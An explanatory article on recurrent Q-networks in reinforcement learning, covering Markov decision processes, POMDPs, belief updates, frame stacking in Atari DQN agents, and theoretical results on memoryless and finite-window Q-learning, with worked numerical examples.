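# Recurrent Q-networks under partial observability: why the Markov assumption fails and when recurrence helps

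## States, observations and Q-learning

A recurrent Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much reward each of an agent's available actions will eventually bring, and carries a memory of earlier inputs from one step to the next. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Q-learning, one of the field's best-known algorithms, has no such memory and assumes that what the agent perceives now is enough for it to choose well. Real sensors often miss information the agent needs, and the recurrent part of the network is meant to make up for this.

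### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. A state includes everything about the environment that affects what happens next. In an MDP, the effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always observes the current state directly.

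"Markov" refers to the property that the future depends on the past only through the present state and action:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0, a_0)$$

The left side predicts the next state and reward from the present alone, while the right side uses the whole past. Because the two sides are equal, the extra information doesn't change the prediction. Chess nearly fits this description. Given the position, whose turn it is, and some information about castling and repeated positions, the order of the earlier moves doesn't affect what can happen next. When the equation holds, at least one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal from every starting point while using only the current state.

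Optimal here means earning the largest expected return, where the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the total reward an agent would expect if the run ended with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

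The Q-value of an action in a state, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking that action and acting optimally from then on. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

An agent that knows the correct Q-values has no need to plan ahead. It takes whichever action has the highest one.

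Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience, without knowing $T$ or $R$. After each step the agent has one piece of evidence: it was in $s$, took $a$, received $r$ and arrived in $s'$. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards what that step suggests:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose a robot's estimate for rolling forward from a doorway is 2.0. It rolls forward, earns a reward of 1, and arrives in a corridor where its two possible actions have estimates of 3.0 and 5.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5, the error is 3.5, and the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. Repeating the step would raise it to 2.665. The target depends on another estimate, the 5.0, so a distant reward affects the estimates for earlier steps only gradually, over many visits.

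Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this procedure converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The main conditions are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that it stores the values discretely, in effect as a table. To keep trying every action, agents commonly act ε-greedily, picking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.

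### The deep Q-network

A table of Q-values is impractical for video games because they have too many states for an agent to visit each one repeatedly. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes pixels as input and outputs Q-values. They tested it on games for the Atari 2600 console.

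The network is convolutional. Its early layers slide small learned filters across the image, so a filter tuned to a ball responds wherever the ball is on the screen. In the 2013 version, two such layers feed a layer of 256 units, and a final layer outputs one Q-value for each available action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), so a single pass through the network yields all the Q-values. Training uses a different form of the Q-learning update. For each step of experience, the program computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, or $y = r$ if the game has ended, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

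Training a Q-network on steps in the order they occur tends to go wrong. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, whereas standard training methods assume independent examples. The agent's current policy also determines what data it sees next, so if moving left looks best, experience from the left side of the screen soon dominates. Mnih and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a replay memory, which *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces to work by Lin in 1992. The agent stores its most recent steps, a million frames' worth, and trains on random batches of 32. This breaks up the correlations, averages over many past behaviours, and lets each step contribute to several updates. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the DeepMind team switched replay off. Shuffling also destroys the order of events,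 but this does not harm DQN because each stored step includes all the input the network needs.

Another problem is that the network computes its own targets. Raising the estimate for one state usually raises it for similar states, including the next one, which moves the target as well. The 2015 version of DQN addresses this with a target network, a copy of the main network that is used only to compute $y$ and stays frozen between refreshes. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the refresh interval as 10,000 training iterations. This interval is a tuning choice, and the agents in *Foveal vision reduces neural resources in agent-based game learning* use 1,000 steps.

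A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. DQN therefore takes the last four frames it has seen as input, a technique known as frame stacking, and can infer velocity from the differences between them. The agent typically sees only every fourth frame of the game, so at 60 frames a second its four images cover roughly a quarter of a second of play.

Using only the last four frames as input, DQN had by 2015 outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any of the 49 that remained partially observable once the agent had four frames. They may have missed some, but their finding suggests that the standard Atari games are a poor place to look for the benefits of a longer memory.

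### When the agent sees only observations

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an underlying MDP with a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when action $a$ has taken the environment to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never sees $s'$. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates an MDP with a frog jumping between lily pads, and a POMDP with the same frog in fog, no longer certain which pad it is on. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* uses the example of machine maintenance, where the controller cannot see the system's internal condition, only outputs probabilistically related to it.

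The states of a POMDP still have the Markov property, but the observations generally do not. In Pong, for example, the current screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the next screen is hard to predict. The previous screen largely removes this ambiguity. The past therefore improves the prediction even when the present observation is known, which the Markov equation rules out.

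Q-learning can still run with $o$ in place of $s$. The result is a memoryless policy, one that chooses actions from the current observation alone. Two states that look identical must then share one estimate for each action. If the target for some action is 5.5 in one state and −1.5 in the other, and the agent meets both equally often, the shared estimate hovers around 2.0, which is wrong for both. Hausknecht and Stone note that a Q-value estimated from an observation can be arbitrarily bad. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a robot finding its way around an office building with a memoryless policy would do the same thing at every spot that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach".

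There is a general cure, at least on paper. Let the history be everything the agent has observed and done so far:

$$H_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The history $H_t$ can serve as the state. The next history is $H_t$ with one more action and observation appended, and its probability depends only on $H_t$ and $a_t$, because $H_t$ already contains all the earlier information. With histories as states, the Markov property therefore holds for any POMDP. Mnih and colleagues use this argument to justify Q-learning on Atari. If every game ends eventually, the possible sequences of screens and actions form a large but finite MDP in which each sequence is a distinct state.

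With ten possible observations and four actions, there are about 2.6 million billion possible histories of observations and actions by the tenth observation, and each further step multiplies that number by 40. No history can recur within an episode, since each is longer than the one before. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, but an agent that treats whole histories as states will rarely be in the same state twice. The input also grows with each step, which doesn't suit a network that takes inputs of fixed size.

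So the agent needs a summary of the history that keeps the information relevant to its decisions. The crudest method is frame stacking, which keeps the last four observations and discards the rest. The belief, which is the probability of each state given the history, keeps all the relevant information, but computing it requires a model of the environment, which Q-learning does not use.

### A learned summary

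A recurrent network offers a compromise. It keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it at every step from its previous value, the new observation and the last action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

The vector has the same length at step 10,000 as at step 1. The function $f$ has adjustable weights, and training determines what it keeps and what it drops. Some designs omit the action from its inputs. A recurrent Q-network computes its Q-values from $h_t$, where an ordinary one would use the observation. This hidden state is part of the network and is distinct from the environment's state, which the agent cannot see. The hope is that $h_t$ will contain enough information about the environment's state. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, suggests a possible advantage over methods that learn to predict the environment, which is that a network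 trained only to estimate future reward may resolve only the hidden facts that affect reward.

Training is not guaranteed to find a good summary. To learn that a detail is worth keeping, the network has to connect it with a reward that may come much later, after many irrelevant observations. Bakker identifies this as the reason recurrent networks had proved hard to train. A frame stack avoids the problem because it does not have to learn what to store, but it cannot use anything older than its window.

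These ideas developed over about fifty years. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) is one of the founding papers on the theory, and Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model and Sondik with the first algorithms to overcome the computational difficulties. In 1998 Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra connected this work from operations research with artificial intelligence, for planners that already have a complete model of their world. Schmidhuber had already proposed recurrent networks as value estimators in 1990, and Lin and Mitchell had followed in 1993. In 2001 Bakker combined long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design built to hold information over long gaps, with Advantage learning, a relative of Q-learning. Bakker tested this combination in a T-shaped maze where a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the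 far end. All ten training runs succeeded with corridors of up to 50 steps, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. DQN appeared in *Nature* in February 2015, and in the same year Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM layer into it to make the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN).

Bakker's maze and Pong are opposite extremes. In a 50-step corridor, the sign drops out of a four-frame stack long before the agent reaches the turn, and training cannot recover it. In Pong, four frames seem to supply all the information a player needs, and a recurrent network must learn to reconstruct from single frames what the stack provides directly. Most practical tasks fall somewhere between the two, and it is rarely obvious in advance where. When does learned recurrence outperform the current observation or a short stack of frames?

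## How occlusion, localisation and missing velocity hide the state

The value of memory depends on what the sensors miss and how long ago the agent could last observe it. The underlying problem is aliasing, where two different states produce the same observation. Aliasing is harmless if the same action is best in both states. If the best actions differ, a memoryless policy will sometimes choose wrongly in at least one of them. More training cannot fix this, because the policy receives the same input in both states.

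### Velocity in a single frame

A Pong ball at column 80 of the screen, moving two columns per frame, will next be at column 82 or column 78, depending on its direction. In terms of position $x$ and velocity $v$, the states $(80, +2)$ and $(80, -2)$ produce the same frame. The previous frame settles the matter:

$$v_t \approx x_t - x_{t-1}$$

A single frame does not show an object's velocity, but subtracting its position in the previous frame from its current position does. If the object bounces between the two frames, the result is wrong, so an extra frame or two is useful. Hausknecht and Stone note that in Frostbite, one frame does not reveal how fast the icebergs are drifting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose camera can deliver the same image at different speeds, so the same action leads to different next states.

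Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how missing velocity affects performance in CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The full observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A memoryless policy reached the maximum score of 500 with the full observation, but averaged 43 when both velocities were set to zero in the input. Adding the two previous observations to the masked input brought the score back to 500, so a short window was enough without recurrence. Mysore trained the agent with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, but a Q-learner with the same input would lack the same information.

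Mysore also turned the Markov equation into a test. A first model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second stage checks whether earlier observations reduce the remaining error. The score was 0 for a trained agent with the full CartPole observation and 0.42 for one with the velocities masked. Under a random policy, masking produced a score of only 0.002, probably because only a trained agent stays in the situations where velocity matters. The test is unreliable. As Mysore made the sensor noise more strongly correlated over time, the score should have risen, but it fell in 8 of 16 pairings of task and learning algorithm.

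### Objects out of sight

A camera image of a parked van looks the same whether or not a pedestrian is walking behind it. Here the age of the missing information is not fixed. It grows for as long as the van blocks the view. If the pedestrian keeps a steady pace and the agent last saw them at time $\tau$, their present position is roughly

$$x_t \approx x_\tau + (t-\tau)(x_\tau - x_{\tau-1})$$

To predict where a hidden pedestrian is, the agent needs two sightings from before the occlusion and the number of steps since. A four-frame stack contains both sightings during the first two hidden frames. By the third it contains only one, which is not enough to estimate velocity, and by the fourth it contains none. The position error also grows with time, so a velocity estimate that is wrong by one pixel per frame puts the prediction ten pixels off after ten frames.

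*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) describes two versions of the game Breakout that isolate this problem. In the fully observable version, the ball has a visible tail whose direction and length show its velocity, so a single frame is enough. In the other, the ball has no tail and disappears whenever it moves downward, which is when the agent needs to position the paddle. The agent must work out the velocity while the ball is rising, then remember where the ball was. It only has to remember a few steps back, but it must do so reliably throughout episodes that can last thousands of steps.

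The formula above works only while the hidden object moves predictably. A pedestrian may stop behind the van or turn back, and the agent then cannot work out where they are from earlier images. At best, it can assign a probability to each possibility.

### Places that look alike

The office robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues has imperfect sensors, so it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. It also sometimes overshoots when it tries to turn. Even perfect sensors would not always let it work out its location from the current view alone, because junctions on different floors can be identical. The robot may need to remember a floor number beside the lift, which it passed hundreds of steps ago. It must also keep track of its actions since then, because two left turns from the lift lead to a different place than two right turns. Any fixed window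 of recent images may be too short to include the floor number.

The robot's uncertainty can also be spread over several separate places. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine it almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A Kalman filter, which many engineering systems use, tracks one best estimate surrounded by an ellipse of likely error, so it would place this robot somewhere between the two most likely floors. A better representation keeps a separate probability for every place the robot might be.

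### The belief and its update

That representation is the belief, the probability $b(s)$ of each state $s$ given the history. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent can compute the new belief $b'$ from the old one, without going back over the history.

The first step is to predict. Before using the new observation, the agent works out where the action has probably taken it. It could have reached $s'$ from any earlier state $s$, so it adds up the routes, each weighted by the probability of having started there:

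$$\Pr(s' \mid a, b) = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Next comes the observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $s'$ after observing $o$ is proportional to its predicted probability times the likelihood, meaning the probability of observing $o$ if $s'$ is the true state. The observation function of the POMDP supplies that likelihood, $O(s',a,o)$. The old belief plays no part in it, because the observation depends only on the action and the state it leads to. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to 1:

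$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, which is the probability the agent would have given to that observation before seeing it.

A small example shows how much past readings can help a robot locate itself. The robot moves around a ring of four cells, with doors at cells 1 and 2 and bare wall at cells 3 and 4. Its sensor distinguishes doors from walls correctly 90% of the time. Each step takes it exactly one cell forward, in numerical order, and from cell 4 it returns to cell 1. It starts with no information about its position, reads "door", moves once, and reads "wall".

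| Step | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 (door) | Cell 3 (wall) | Cell 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight by "door" | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Normalise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Predict one move | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weight by "wall" | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Normalise | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The robot now gives a probability of 0.81 to cell 3, the only wall cell that comes directly after a door. A robot that used the "wall" reading alone would give cells 3 and 4 a probability of 0.45 each. The extra confidence comes entirely from one earlier reading and the knowledge that the robot has moved.

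A new reading does not always make the robot more certain of its position. If the robot moves again and reads "wall", it becomes 89% sure that it is in cell 4. If it reads "door", which it had given only an 18% chance, cells 1 and 4 are equally likely, at 45% each. Either the robot was in cell 4 and the sensor has just made a mistake, or it was one cell further on than it thought.

The same update can account for unreliable movement. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four cells lie in a row with a recognisable goal at cell 3, and each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The robot starts equally likely to be in any of the other cells, then tries to move east twice without seeing the goal. The probability that it is in cell 4, at the eastern end, rises from 0.333 to 0.45 after the first move and 0.736 after the second. It rises because a robot that started in cell 1 or 2 would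 probably have reached the goal by then.

### Why the belief is enough, and why a learner lacks it

To choose well, an agent has to predict each action's reward and the observation that follows, and it can do both from its belief. The expected immediate reward is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, and the denominator of the belief update is the probability of each observation. Once the observation arrives, the update determines the next belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same expected rewards and observation probabilities for any later actions, so the agent gains nothing by remembering which one occurred. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic for the history.

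Beliefs therefore have the Markov property even though observations do not. Treating each belief as a state turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy for this "belief MDP" produces optimal behaviour in the original problem. However, the belief MDP is hard to solve because even four cells allow infinitely many beliefs.

The most probable state alone is not an adequate summary. Suppose the robot on the ring can try to dock at a charger in cell 3, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 20 for trying anywhere else. If its belief that it is in cell 3 is 0.81, the attempt is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.3 on average. At 0.45 the attempt is worth −6.5, and the robot should gather more evidence first. In both cases, no cell is more probable than cell 3. A POMDP needs no special category for actions that gather information, such as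 reading a sign, because their value comes from the better decisions that later beliefs allow.

An agent can act optimally given its history without knowing the full state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, illustrate this with the game Battleship. A complete record of hits and misses contains everything the agent can learn from past observations, but the ships remain hidden. An agent that could see them would do better than any agent that relied on perfect memory alone.

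The update also requires the correct transition function $T$ and observation function $O$. If the sensor on the ring were correct only 60% of the time, the same two readings would justify a belief of 0.36 that the robot is in cell 3. A robot that still assumed 90% accuracy would compute a belief of 0.81 and try to dock, losing 9.2 on average.

A Q-learner starts without the transition or observation function. In an MDP it could estimate the transitions by counting how often each state follows another, but here it never observes the states. To learn how often the sensor reads "door" in cell 1, for instance, it would have to know when it was in cell 1. Problem size is another obstacle. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller considered reinforcement learning on belief states promising for small problems, but found that computing or even storing a full belief becomes intractable in large ones, so they used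 approximate beliefs.

A recurrent network's update, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, has the same form as the belief update, with the hidden state in place of the belief. It needs no model of the environment, but the network has to learn the rule that Bayes' theorem would otherwise supply, and the hidden state need not consist of probabilities.

### Eight forms of partial observability

Sensors can miss more than velocity, location and occluded objects. Tao and colleagues distinguish eight forms of partial observability that are common in reinforcement learning research.

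| Form | What the agent cannot observe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | The exact values behind error-prone readings | CartPole with random noise added to its measurements |
| Visual occlusion | Whatever lies behind other things or too far away | A maze whose walls block the view |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The condition or whereabouts of objects | RockSample, where the agent must test which rocks are good and remember the results |
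| Spatial uncertainty | The agent's own location, and often the map | A maze seen in first person |
| Moment features | The position or the velocity of a moving body | A simulated walker that senses only velocities |
| Unknown opposition | The policies of other agents | A game against an unfamiliar opponent |
| Episode nonstationarity | What has changed since the last episode | ProcGen games, which generate a new level each time |
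| Needle in a haystack | An arbitrary sequence shown earlier | Repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards in reverse order |

Tao and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive, and one environment can belong to several categories. Crafter, a survival game played from pixels, combines occlusion, spatial uncertainty and objects that leave the screen. Tao and colleagues built a benchmark from this scheme but left out unknown opposition, which has its own large literature, and the card-deck type, which they regard as purely a test of memory length.

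The categories describe what is missing, not how much memory an agent needs to recover it. Moment features show this most clearly, because the category includes both tasks that hide velocity and tasks that hide position. An agent that senses positions can recover velocity by subtracting two recent observations, as in Pong, so it needs only two frames. An agent that senses only velocities must recover position by adding up every movement since it last knew where it was, which may take the whole episode and lets errors accumulate.

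Noise also varies in how much it hides the state. Tao and colleagues observe that agents without memory do well on the noisy versions of CartPole and Pendulum, so those tasks are poor tests of memory. Errors that persist from one reading to the next can be much more damaging. In Mysore's experiments, strongly correlated noise cut one agent's CartPole score from 500 to 53, though such noise also has a larger overall spread, which may explain part of the drop.

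### Is an Atari game an MDP or a POMDP?

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of RAM, and a game has almost nowhere else to keep object positions, timers and the number of lives from one frame to the next. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the emulator-based set of games (ALE) on which researchers test agents such as DQN, points out that the RAM is Markovian and the screen is not. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) adds that the console has no screen buffer and computes each image from its current state. The image can therefore leave out parts of the state but cannot add to it. A frame of 160 by 210 pixels, at 7 bits per pixel, contains about 230 times as many bits as the RAM, yet it can still lack information that the RAM holds.

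Treating the RAM as the state is not quite accurate. The emulator also has registers and timers, although *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) explains that the RAM and the joystick input are enough to infer what comes next. Some cartridges also contained extra memory. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) identifies another exception in six of the 104 games ALE supported at the time. These six, including Pong and Breakout, use a paddle controller, a dial whose current rotation affects the game but is not stored in RAM. The other 98 use a joystick, which has no memory of its own. For the six paddle games, the state is the RAM plus the position of the dial.

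*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes how the Atari screen is usually processed before an agent receives it. The emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames, then merges the last two into one image by taking the brighter value at each pixel. Merging is necessary because Atari games often draw an object only in every other frame, relying on the slow fade of 1970s television screens, so a single raw frame may lack the object. The agent receives the last four merged images, which draw on eight raw frames from a span of fourteen.

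This is nearly enough in most games because their designers put almost everything a player needs on the screen. The main thing missing from a still image is motion, which two or three images reveal. One exception is Montezuma's Revenge. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) notes that optimal play in this game requires memory, because the current screen does not show which rewards the player has collected or which monsters they have killed in other rooms. Hausknecht and Stone included it among the 49 games in which they could identify no partial observability given four frames, so their assessment was somewhat too generous. They did mention Blackjack, where the dealer's cards are hidden, as a clear POMDP that ALE did not support, though it was on Nelson's list of supported games six years later.

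Even Pong is not strictly an MDP when the state is four frames. The ALE paper reports that the paddle responds nonlinearly, and that predicting its movement exactly requires the last 18 actions. DQN still plays Pong very well, presumably because small errors in predicting the paddle's movement rarely change the best action.

Castro argues that researchers should treat ALE as a POMDP, and frame stacking as one way of coping with it. His evidence is that DQN's scores on five games change substantially with the number of frames stacked or skipped. But the scores could change for other reasons, since skipping more frames also changes how often the agent can act, and a different stack changes what the network has to learn. Applying the definition is more direct. An Atari game is an MDP if the input is the RAM, plus the dial in games that use one, and generally a POMDP if the input is a single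 screen. With four stacked frames, at least some games are still formally POMDPs, but the remaining hidden information usually makes little difference to the best action.

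## What theory proves about learning with and without memory

On most Atari games, four frames leave out little that would change the best action, but in other tasks the missing information may matter more. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that an agent that cannot tell two states apart can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Their example is small enough to solve by hand.

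### Two states that look the same

The environment has two states, and the agent receives the same observation in both. In state 1, action A earns +1 and moves the environment to state 2, while action B earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. In state 2, B earns +1 and moves the environment to state 1, while A earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. Each run starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9.

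An agent that could see the state would earn +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A deterministic memoryless policy always receives the same observation, so it must choose A forever or B forever. Choosing A forever earns +1 on the first step if the agent starts in state 1, and −1 on every other step. The return is −8 from state 1 and −10 from state 2, or −9 on average. Choosing B forever gives the same average.

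Choosing each action by coin toss does much better, with an expected return of 0. In an MDP, no random policy beats the best deterministic one, but here randomness stops the agent from repeating the same mistake indefinitely.

Alternating between A and B does better still, with an average return of 9. If the first guess is right, every later action is right too, and the return is 10. If it is wrong, the agent loses 1 and the state does not change, so the next action is right and the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

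| What the agent uses | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A in state 1, B in state 2 | 10 |
| The observation and its own last action | Alternate A and B | 9 |
| The observation alone, with random choices allowed | Toss a coin | 0 |
| The observation alone, without random choices | Always A, or always B | −9 |

Alternation works because A always leaves the environment in state 2 and B always leaves it in state 1, whatever state it was in before. The last action therefore identifies the current state. The agent loses 1 on average, compared with an agent that sees the state, because it has to guess on the first step. No agent that starts without knowing the state can avoid that loss, so more than one bit of memory would not help. The bit has to record the last action. A stack of past observations, however long, would be useless because all the observations are identical.

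The loss has no upper limit in the sense that making every reward 100 times larger would also make the gaps between these policies 100 times larger.

### What Q-learning converges to without memory

Q-learning on observations has only two numbers to learn in this problem, $Q(A)$ and $Q(B)$. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning of this kind still converges if the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action and keeps reaching every state. The limit satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

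$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid o,a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\right]$$

The new term, $P(s \mid o,a)$, is the fraction of the time that the environment is in state $s$ when the exploring agent observes $o$ and takes action $a$. The equation averages over the hidden states, using these fractions as weights.

An agent that explores uniformly spends half its time in each state. The average reward for action A is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the same is true for B. Both Q-values must therefore equal 0.9 times the larger of the two, which is possible only if both are 0, so Q-learning gives no basis for preferring either action. A greedy agent that always breaks the tie in favour of A earns −9.

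The Q-values also depend on how the agent explores. If it chooses A 75% of the time, it spends 75% of its time in state 2, because A always leads there, and in state 2 A is the wrong action. The average reward is then −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the equation gives $Q(A) = 4$ and $Q(B) = 5$. Exploring mostly with B would reverse the preference. In both cases the preferred action looks good only because the other one has usually come before it. An agent that explores mostly with A and then always chooses B gets −9, although it estimated 5. In an MDP, by contrast, Watkins and Dayan's theorem gives the same Q-values for any exploration that keeps trying every action in every state.

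An ε-greedy agent has a further problem because its exploration depends on its estimates. Once it favours B, it spends most of its time in state 1, where A is better. Its estimates then shift towards A until it favours A, and the process reverses, so neither preference is stable. The convergence theorem does not apply because it requires exploration to stay fixed.

Aliasing also interferes with how Q-learning passes value back from one step to the next. Suppose two observations, X and Y, both lead to a third, Z, with no immediate reward. A reward of 2 reliably follows Z after X, but not after Y. Z has a single estimate, so a one-step method gives X and Y the same value. Averaging complete returns would give them different values. This may be why *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning often does poorly under partial observability, while Loch and Singh had good results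 with sarsa(λ), a related method that uses longer stretches of actual reward. Memoryless policies can be fairly good in many such problems, but Littman showed that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it in every case.

Under partial observability, it is not obvious how to define the best memoryless policy. In an MDP, a single policy is optimal from every state. Singh and colleagues gave a partially observable example in which any policy change that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another, because it changes which hidden state the agent is usually in when it sees the second. They recommended comparing policies by average reward per step.

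### How long a window has to be

The natural fix is to give Q-learning a window of the last $N$ observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, note that earlier researchers had tried this in experiments but had not proved that it converges or shown what it converges to. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover these windows because they are not generally Markov.

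Kara and Yüksel proved that the Q-values converge under mild conditions on exploration, and identified their limit. The learned Q-values are optimal for an agent that approximates its belief by discarding everything older than the window, assuming a fixed prior at the window's start, and applying the belief update to the observations and actions inside it. The loss in performance depends on how much the prior still affects the belief at the end of the window.

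Filter stability means that this influence fades over time. A filter is stable if two agents that start with different beliefs move toward the same belief as they receive the same observations and take the same actions.

In the four-cell ring example, the robot started with no idea of its position and gave cell 3 a probability of 0.81 after two readings. Suppose a second robot started 70% sure that it was in cell 4, with 10% on each of the other cells. After the same two readings, it would give cell 3 a probability of 0.76. The total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all cells, falls from 0.45 to about 0.06. A window of two readings therefore recovers most of what a longer memory would provide here.

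Beliefs can converge for two reasons. Random transitions can erase the effect of the starting point, or the observations can be informative enough to correct a wrong belief. Only the second reason applies on the ring, because the robot always moves exactly one cell. With a useless sensor, the two beliefs would rotate around the ring without getting any closer. Kara and Yüksel showed that, under explicit conditions that make the filter exponentially stable, the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

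Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, obtained exponential stability from the sensors alone, with no condition on how the environment moves. They call a POMDP observable if different beliefs always predict noticeably different observations. For some constant $c > 0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\sum_o \left| \Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b') \right| \;\ge\; c \sum_s \left| b(s) - b'(s) \right|$$

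A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, satisfies this condition with $c = ½$. The expected disagreement between two beliefs then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, but the factor guaranteed in the detailed proof is $1 - c^4/2^{40}$, which is very close to 1. For this sensor, that guarantee would require a window of around 100 trillion steps to remove the effect of a poor prior over four states. The real rate is presumably far faster, and the theorem is valuable for showing that the decay is exponential.

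This definition of observability rules out aliasing. If two states give identical readings, an agent certain of one and an agent certain of the other predict the same observations, so no positive $c$ satisfies the definition. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their condition needs at least as many possible observations as states. It suits a noisy sensor that responds a little differently to every state, but not a robot in a building with identical junctions. The ring also fails the condition, since cells 1 and 2 both have doors. The robot there recovers its position from the order of the readings, but the condition covers only single observations.

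### The T-maze and memory traces

In Bakker's T-maze, the agent must remember the sign at the start of the corridor to know which way to turn at the junction. Suppose that reaching back to the sign takes a window of $k$ observations. A window of $k-1$ observations is the same whichever sign the agent saw, so the agent can do no better than guess. A window of $k$ includes the sign, but the number of possible windows, and therefore the size of a table of Q-values, grows exponentially with $k$.

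One bit of memory solves the maze for any corridor length:

$$m_t = \begin{cases} o_t & \text{if } o_t \text{ is a sign} \\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter is not stable in this maze. Two agents that enter the corridor with opposite beliefs about the correct turn will observe the same walls and keep disagreeing until they reach the end. The theorems about short windows therefore do not apply, because they rely on old information losing its value. A recurrent network can help most when old information stays useful.

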